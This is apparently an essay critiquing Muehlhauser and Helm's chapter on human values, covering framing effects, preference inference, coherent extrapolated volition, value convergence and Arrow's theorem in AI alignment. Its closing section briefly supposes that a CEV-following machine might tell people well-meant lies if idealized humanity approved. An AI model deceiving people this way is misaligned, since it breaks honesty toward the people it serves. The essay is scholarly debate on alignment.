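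This defence is harder to use against Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment on framing, the chapter's other main citation. They asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. When the same programme was described as leaving 400 dead, 22% chose it. The effect has replicated in dozens of samples, though it was smaller. It is hard to believe that these people's values distinguish between 200 survivors and 400 deaths out of 600.

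### The hidden utility function

Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that some of what underlies people's inconsistent behaviour may itself be consistent. They draw on a distinction between two ways the brain assigns value. *Model-free* valuation favours actions that were rewarded before, while *model-based* valuation judges an action by its predicted results. Suppose a café that someone visits every morning starts serving terrible coffee. Model-based valuation would send her elsewhere as soon as she heard, but model-free valuation would keep sending her back until enough bad cups had weakened the habit.

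Planning takes a lot of computation, and the chapter suggests that evolution first produced the "stupid" method, which takes less. Each person may therefore have "something like a 'hidden' utility function" in the model-based system, which habits keep overruling. Researchers might be able to extract this function if they could tell when habits overrule it.

In 2004, Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen proposed algorithms that learn a utility function from inconsistent choices by treating the inconsistencies as random deviations from a true one. Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but the effects of habit do not. If our customer went back to the bad café nine mornings out of ten, such an algorithm would probably infer that she liked the coffee. Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal handles this better, provided that somebody can identify the habitual choices.

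Later work makes that look harder. The standard test is the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in a 2011 paper that the chapter cites. A player first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage, but 30% of the time it leads to the other option's stage. The player then chooses again and may win money. Suppose the player wins after reaching the less likely stage. A model-free learner repeats the first choice because it was followed by a win, while a model-based learner switches because the other option leads to that stage more often. People seemed to do a mixture of both. Signals in the striatum, a brain region that researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected both kinds of valuation, so the two systems were not neatly separate.

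Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare then found in 2020 that people given clearer instructions planned nearly all the time. They also showed that someone who only plans, but misunderstands the task, can appear to act partly from habit. A researcher extracting someone's "true" values would have to distinguish habits from mistaken beliefs, and even this simple game does not reliably separate the two.

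The task also can't show that the model-based system has consistent *values*, because the experimenters supply the goal, money, and participants don't have to weigh honesty against kindness. The chapter's own examples of inconsistency don't look like clashes with habit either. Someone reading about Allais's lotteries for the first time has no habit to follow, and presumably deliberates. If deliberation produces inconsistent choices, removing the habits will not reveal a utility function. Muehlhauser seems to have known the idea was speculative, since the title of his forum post about it ends in "(Maybe)".

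Researchers still disagree about whether brains compute value in the economist's sense. Muehlhauser and Helm report that neuroscientists have located neurons whose firing rates encode the expected subjective value of possible actions. But Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not, by default, represent value on a common scale. Activity that tracks value could come from another process, such as comparing options feature by feature. On the other side, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues (2020) changed monkeys' choices between juices by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, where many of these neurons are. That is good evidence that the region takes part in choosing between juices, but it falls far short of showing that the brain stores a utility function covering everything a person cares about.

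### Why behaviour is not enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split an agent into a reward function R, which stands for what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. Because people make mistakes, p need not be rational. But an observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of R and p produce the same behaviour.

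Suppose Ann always picks tea over coffee. Perhaps her reward R gives tea 1 and coffee 0, and her planner p picks whatever scores highest. But she would also always pick tea if her reward were −R, which gives tea −1 and coffee 0, and her planner were −p, which picks whatever scores lowest. On this second account, she hates tea and is perfectly incompetent at getting what she wants. Observing her further can't show which account is right, because both predict the same behavior in every case.

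Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work, since adding two minus signs hardly makes an account more complicated. Other absurd accounts may be simpler than the sensible one. One treats the agent as perfectly rational and rewards it for doing exactly what it does, so that every blunder was intended. A realistic account takes more information because it has to describe both a person's values and their particular biases.

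The result counts against learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone. Muehlhauser and Helm also want to use brain data, which could rule out some pairs, for example by showing that Ann's brain contains nothing like a planner that seeks the worst. But no scan shows which circuits represent what she wants and which produce errors. Muehlhauser and Helm draw that distinction themselves when they say that people would not reflectively endorse their model-free valuations. This is plausible for the café and less so for a parent's habitual tenderness toward a child. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows such assumptions, but shows that somebody has to make them and that they are partly assumptions about what matters.

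### Are values complex, or only numerous?

To argue that human values are complex, the chapter relies on evidence that the brain has several valuation processes. It adds that the brain may combine separate values for a thing's many properties, and that value shifts with attention or with whether people think they own something. These findings describe how the brain assigns value, which can be more or less complex than the values themselves. A complicated mechanism can serve a simple goal, as in a chess program, and a simple learning rule can leave someone with very intricate tastes after forty years of experience. The neuroscience therefore makes complex values plausible but doesn't establish how complex they are.

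In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx denies that human values are irreducibly complex. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because people value their health and scorpions threaten it. Many values are instrumental in this way, so a machine could infer them from more basic ones without a separate entry for each.

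In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her even if she places no value on vaccination itself. An ordinary utility function could record the 15 but not the reason for it. A machine that represented the reason could predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she turned out to be immune.

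This is a good reply to anyone who infers complexity from the number of things people want, and it helps with situations that nobody has faced before. It does not show that the basic values are few, because the formula works equally well with three intrinsic values or three thousand. Scorpions are an easy case because hardly any basic value counts in their favour. Cases where basic values conflict are harder, and there a machine needs the weights. De Font-Reaulx also assumes that people's values fit together rationally, citing the research on subjective value that Hayden and Niv dispute, but the framing experiments show that they sometimes do not.

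### Does the case need any of this?

In his first essay for the IEET, Danaher doubted that the psychology improves the chapter's critique of simply giving a machine good values. He promised to explain why in his second essay, but there he only remarked that human brains identify moral values in complex and sometimes contradictory ways, so copying a brain into a machine would probably cause problems too.

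The doubt is still reasonable. A machine that maximized pleasure would go wrong because people want more than pleasure, and we can see that without brain scans. If Danaher is right that the question should be about the best available *moral* values, facts about what people happen to want matter even less.

These findings matter much more to the chapter's own proposal. A designer who wants to start from people's values needs a way to learn what they are. Choice blindness is a reason not to rely on people's explanations of their own choices, and framing effects are a reason not to assume that every choice reflects what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that no amount of observation can determine people's values without assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

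## Would extrapolated values be coherent, and would they converge?

People treat some of their desires as mistakes. In an example from Muehlhauser and Helm, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Philosophers call her wish a *second-order desire*, a desire about one's own desires. A machine that served every present desire would therefore serve some that people wish they didn't have. Muehlhauser and Helm would rather build a world that fits the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had formed those desires in ways they approve of.

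They describe the end of this process as *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which someone has adjusted particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Suppose a man thinks it monstrous to let a child drown rather than ruin an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. If he can see no moral difference between the two cases, he has to give up one of these views.

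The philosophical theories behind the proposal go back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the idea that a man's good is what he would desire now if he foresaw all the consequences of his options. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) explain a flaw in the simplest version of these theories. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and has no desire to look. Several philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would *advise* the actual self to do.

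Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends the idea to humanity. The AI would act on what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". It would do so "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Agreement is thus partly a condition for the AI to act, and it should do very little if people's extrapolated wishes mostly conflict.

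For the proposal to achieve much, the extrapolated values of any one person must be consistent with each other (coherence), and different people's values must grow more alike as they are extrapolated (convergence).

### What reflection is supposed to fix

Muehlhauser and Helm claim several advantages for extrapolation. The machine would serve people's considered wishes instead of whatever they want today. Moral progress could continue, whereas a goal system written in 1700 might have preserved slavery forever. Reflection might also resolve contradictions, since people who notice a clash between their preferences sometimes drop one, and it might bring different people's values closer together. It might make values simpler too. They ask whether a person who could choose their own preferences would still demand ice cream. Simpler and more consistent values would be better suited to a machine's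 goal system.

Extrapolation still has to start from people's complicated present values. Yudkowsky gave the clearest account of how this could work in a comment on the essay by Muehlhauser and Williamson. In his example, a man reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. The AI builds a model that predicts his decision, separates what he wants from what he believes, replaces his beliefs with its own knowledge, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that he will leave the glass alone, and the programmers didn't have to specify anything about thirst or poison.

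Nobody has to write out the complicated values, but the machine still has to infer them, which requires separating what people want from their beliefs and errors. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is not enough to make this separation. Yudkowsky granted that a model accurate enough to predict people would be very messy, and that extracting consistent values from it is not a trivial problem.

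There isn't much reason to expect reflection to simplify people's values. People who learn about music, for example, usually come to care about more distinctions. Simpler values would mainly be convenient for the programmer, and they wouldn't necessarily be better. People might have the simplest values if a machine rewired them to want only to lie on the ground.

Inconsistency may even be useful. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), living things have many separate drives that respond to different challenges, and when one favours an extreme course, others hold it back. A process that removed every conflict between drives might also remove this restraint.

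But a person can have consistent values and still avoid extremes. Suppose a woman divides ten hours between work and friends, and her utility is the square root of the hours she works plus the square root of the hours she spends with friends. Ten hours of work give her a utility of about 3.2, while five hours of each give her about 4.5, so she splits her time evenly. The danger is that extrapolation might drop one of the things she values for the sake of simplicity. If it dropped friends, she would work all ten hours.

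### Which better self?

Muehlhauser and Helm put the choice of procedure first on their list of difficulties, and they single out "grown up farther together" as especially vulnerable. They don't say why, but one worry is that this clause could produce agreement without anyone having found a good reason for it, since people raised together often agree because their upbringing shaped them alike.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to ideal preference theories, thinks there is a more basic problem. If people's values were written in a slot in their brains, we could increase their knowledge and check that the slot hadn't changed. Without such a slot, a person's "true" values are whatever the extrapolation procedure produces, so we can't test the procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

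Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. More facts won't settle which it is, so they won't settle whether the altruist's idealized self should read the novel.

People's own wishes don't clearly settle which procedure to use, because those wishes conflict too. Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should outrank an ordinary one. If Mary wishes she didn't want cake only because her cruel husband mocks her weight, we might well side with her desire for cake. Letting the idealized self choose the procedure doesn't help either, because almost any procedure will produce a person who approves of it.

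Carlsmith thinks idealization can still rule out some outcomes, even if his possible idealized selves disagree about the best one. For example, hardly any plausible process of idealization would leave him wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. Beyond that, he thinks people have to decide which of those selves to trust. This is awkward for anyone designing a machine to discover what people really value, because on some questions there may be no answer to discover until somebody makes that choice.

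### A parliament of one

The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisor theories in 1994, and Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether the objections also threaten CEV. They thought working out humanity's volition might require at least partly working out each individual's, which they called "Personal CEV".

Sobel's first objection is that there are too many voices. A person's outlook changes over the years, so the informed versions of that person at thirty and at sixty may give conflicting advice. Choosing one is arbitrary, and combining them requires some way to weigh their preferences against each other.

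The next two objections depend on the claims that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make us unfit to judge another. Sobel thought the best hope was an advisor who lives each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and gets all the memories back at the end. But if the advisor has lived as both a nun and a gambler, remembering the convent may be very different from having been a nun, so the advisor may still misjudge that life. The experience might also drive the advisor insane.

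Lastly, an advisor used to being nearly perfect might think the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as we might think the same of ourselves after a severe brain injury.

Muehlhauser and Williamson first reply that ideal advisor theories usually try to *define* what is good for someone, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV is a way for an AI to *find out* what is good for someone, and it only has to be accurate enough, just as a thermometer can be useful even if it is half a degree out.

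The comparison works only if there are facts about a person's values that the procedure can get right or wrong. If Carlsmith is right that nothing fixes those values before the procedure runs, then the procedure partly defines them after all. Muehlhauser and Williamson can still fall back on the looser test of whether the resulting world would be, in Yudkowsky's phrase, a "Nice Place to Live".

They also sketch a procedure inspired by an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of a person, starting from different times and developing along different paths, and gives some of them seats in a parliament where they vote and make trades. The parliament can combine the voices, and it needs no amnesia because no member has to live several lives.

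The parliament mostly fails to answer the fourth objection, as they admit, and it creates new problems. No member would have the experience to compare every life. If most paths ended in madness, choosing members at random would produce a parliament whose members were mostly mad. The simulated people might also matter morally, which bears on a worry Muehlhauser and Helm list, that extrapolation could itself do unacceptable harm. One commenter asked why a vote should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

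Yudkowsky replied in the comments to the fourth objection. People judge gains and losses relative to their current situation, and losses typically weigh two to two and a half times as much as equal gains. This habit can make their preferences circular, so a procedure that makes their values consistent has to remove it. The resulting advisor would compare outcomes directly and would not see ordinary life as a terrible loss. It would also know how much a modest improvement would delight the actual person. This is a good reply, provided the procedure can make someone's values consistent.

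Yudkowsky also questioned whether living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he didn't want that opinion to count as a reason to give him heroin. He preferred an advisor that judges possible lives by his present values. Such an advisor wouldn't recommend heroin, but it could be unfair to the nun, whose life may contain goods that an outsider's present values don't recognize. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had moved this problem elsewhere rather than solved it.

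### Two believers and no gods

Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate their hope of convergence with a single example. Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah. When both learn that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their desires "may converge to some degree".

Each man's desire depends on a belief about what exists, so correcting the belief can remove the desire. But this shows only how a difference might disappear. Johnny may still value forgiveness and Abir discipline, and they may still disagree about how to raise children.

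Suppose two people accept the same forecasts about two economic policies. Under the first, average income is $60,000 and the poorest live on $15,000. Under the second, the average is $50,000 and the poorest have $25,000. One person prefers the first policy because people are richer on average, and the other prefers the second because the poorest do better. Neither has made a factual mistake for extrapolation to correct. Argument or seeing poverty up close might still change somebody's mind, but nothing guarantees that the two would agree.

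In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) examined the philosopher Michael Smith's argument that they would. Smith held that people's desires would converge if they had no false beliefs, had all the relevant true ones, and deliberated correctly. Differences in taste seem to refute this, since full information won't make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith answered that a person's tastes are part of the circumstances. He preferred beer, but he could agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar.

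In reply, Sobel used the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach was a taste, because he was willing to eat it if he came to like it. His opposition to cruelty was an ideal, because it applied even if he came to want to be cruel. For Smith to be right, fully rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the ideals. These include personal ideals as well as moral ones, such as some people's wish to dress fashionably even if they stopped caring about fashion. Sobel concluded that Smith had not justified his confidence that such differences would disappear. This doesn't prove that they would survive, but anyone who predicts convergence still has a lot to justify.

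Even full convergence in Smith's sense might not help a machine. Smith would count two people as having the same desire if each wanted the larger slice of cake for himself, although they can't both have it. Yudkowsky's formula therefore also requires wishes that "cohere rather than interfere".

Vallverdú's commentary implies that no amount of reflection would make communities' values converge, because the basic concepts behind each community's ethics are "beyond any rational approach". His evidence is the variety of existing moral codes, which shows where communities start but is much weaker evidence of where reflection would take them. He allows that people could draw up a minimal set of shared rules, and a machine that acted only where extrapolated wishes agreed might end up with something similar.

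Vallverdú's point that different bodies produce different ethics may apply more widely than he suggests, because a fully informed human would also need something very unlike a human brain. Carlsmith imagines one the size of a galaxy. If bodies shape values, this fully informed advisor's values could change for reasons unrelated to knowing more.

### Adding up what people want

Where values don't converge, somebody has to combine them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all four of these modest conditions. The rule works for any set of individual rankings, places one option above another whenever everyone does, ranks any two options without regard to how people rank a third, and doesn't simply copy one person's ranking.

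In their last footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm write that this is a severe problem only if we model preferences *ordinally*, as rankings. They say neuroscience has shown that brains encode preferences *cardinally*, with numbers that also reflect how much better one option is than another.

Such numbers don't solve the problem unless we can compare one person's with another's. Suppose Rosa and Ben must choose between a park and a library, and the machine adds up their utilities:

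| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 10 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 13 | 12 |
| Ben, with his numbers doubled | 6 | 16 |
| New total | 16 | 20 |

If we double Ben's numbers, he still prefers the library and would make all the same choices between gambles, because every expected utility has doubled too. Yet the doubling changes the winner from the park to the library. Amartya Sen proved more generally in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's impossibility remains when people have cardinal utilities that can't be compared between people.

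Brain recordings don't supply the missing comparison by themselves. A neuron firing forty times a second in Rosa's brain need not represent as strong a want as one firing at the same rate in Ben's. We could give everybody's best option a 1 and their worst a 0, but then a person choosing between two flavours of ice cream would count as much as one choosing between life and death. Any such rule involves a judgment about fairness. Elsewhere in the chapter, Muehlhauser and Helm mention the difficulty of comparing utilities between people, but they overlook it in the footnote.

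*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes too far in the other direction. It concludes from Arrow's theorem that humanity has no coherent overall goal, and that an AI which amplified human conflicts would therefore be aligned with humanity as it really is. But Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out acting on preferences that everyone shares. The paper grants that people share the goal of human survival, and an AI that inflamed their conflicts could endanger that survival.

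### Planning for disagreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that people reasoning under ideal conditions would agree. They attribute it to Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, among others, and cite research on disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think.

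That research concerns real people, who are nowhere near fully informed, so it can't rule out convergence under ideal conditions. But those who expect convergence have no evidence from fully informed people either. The charge is also a little unfair to CEV, because under CEV the machine would act where people's wishes converge, and they need not converge everywhere. Leibo and colleagues also object, more fairly, that CEV gives a hypothetical, idealized humanity authority over the actual one.

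They propose that AI systems follow the norms of the communities they work in. They argue that societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise rather than shared values. But courts can settle disputes only while no party is strong enough to ignore them, and Muehlhauser and Helm were worried about a machine powerful enough to ignore everyone.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. People can still hit a narrow target if they aim at it, just as they build many aeroplanes even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. But if there is no objective moral truth, people who start from different values are unlikely to converge on the same target. If there is such a truth, it may be too strange to motivate them.

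Moorhouse and MacAskill consider partial convergence with trade more plausible. Suppose one group cares mostly about preserving wilderness on Earth and another about filling distant galaxies with happy minds. Each can have nearly everything it wants without persuading the other. But trade is vulnerable to extortion. A group could threaten to create something the other finds horrifying unless it gets its way, and such threats could eliminate the gains from trade.

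Another option is to give AI a less demanding task. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that AI serving many people should follow norms suited to their divergent interests. AI could do either without a complete, consistent account of what anybody wants. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to help people flourish, but leave individuals and communities to decide what flourishing means for them. This leaves open what to do when a community's idea of flourishing harms its own members.

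Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that CEV requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. They propose that developers train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to local values only within those limits. They defend these standards as useful for almost any set of goals, so the standards don't determine which goals a machine should pursue.

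The two approaches differ on well-meant lies. If an idealized humanity approved of such lies, a machine following CEV would tell them, but the one Kazeev and Phan describe would not. Kazeev and Phan trust a value people hold now over any that might replace it after reflection. Carlsmith's argument suggests that somebody has to make a choice of this kind at some point, and a designer who picks an extrapolation procedure has made one too.
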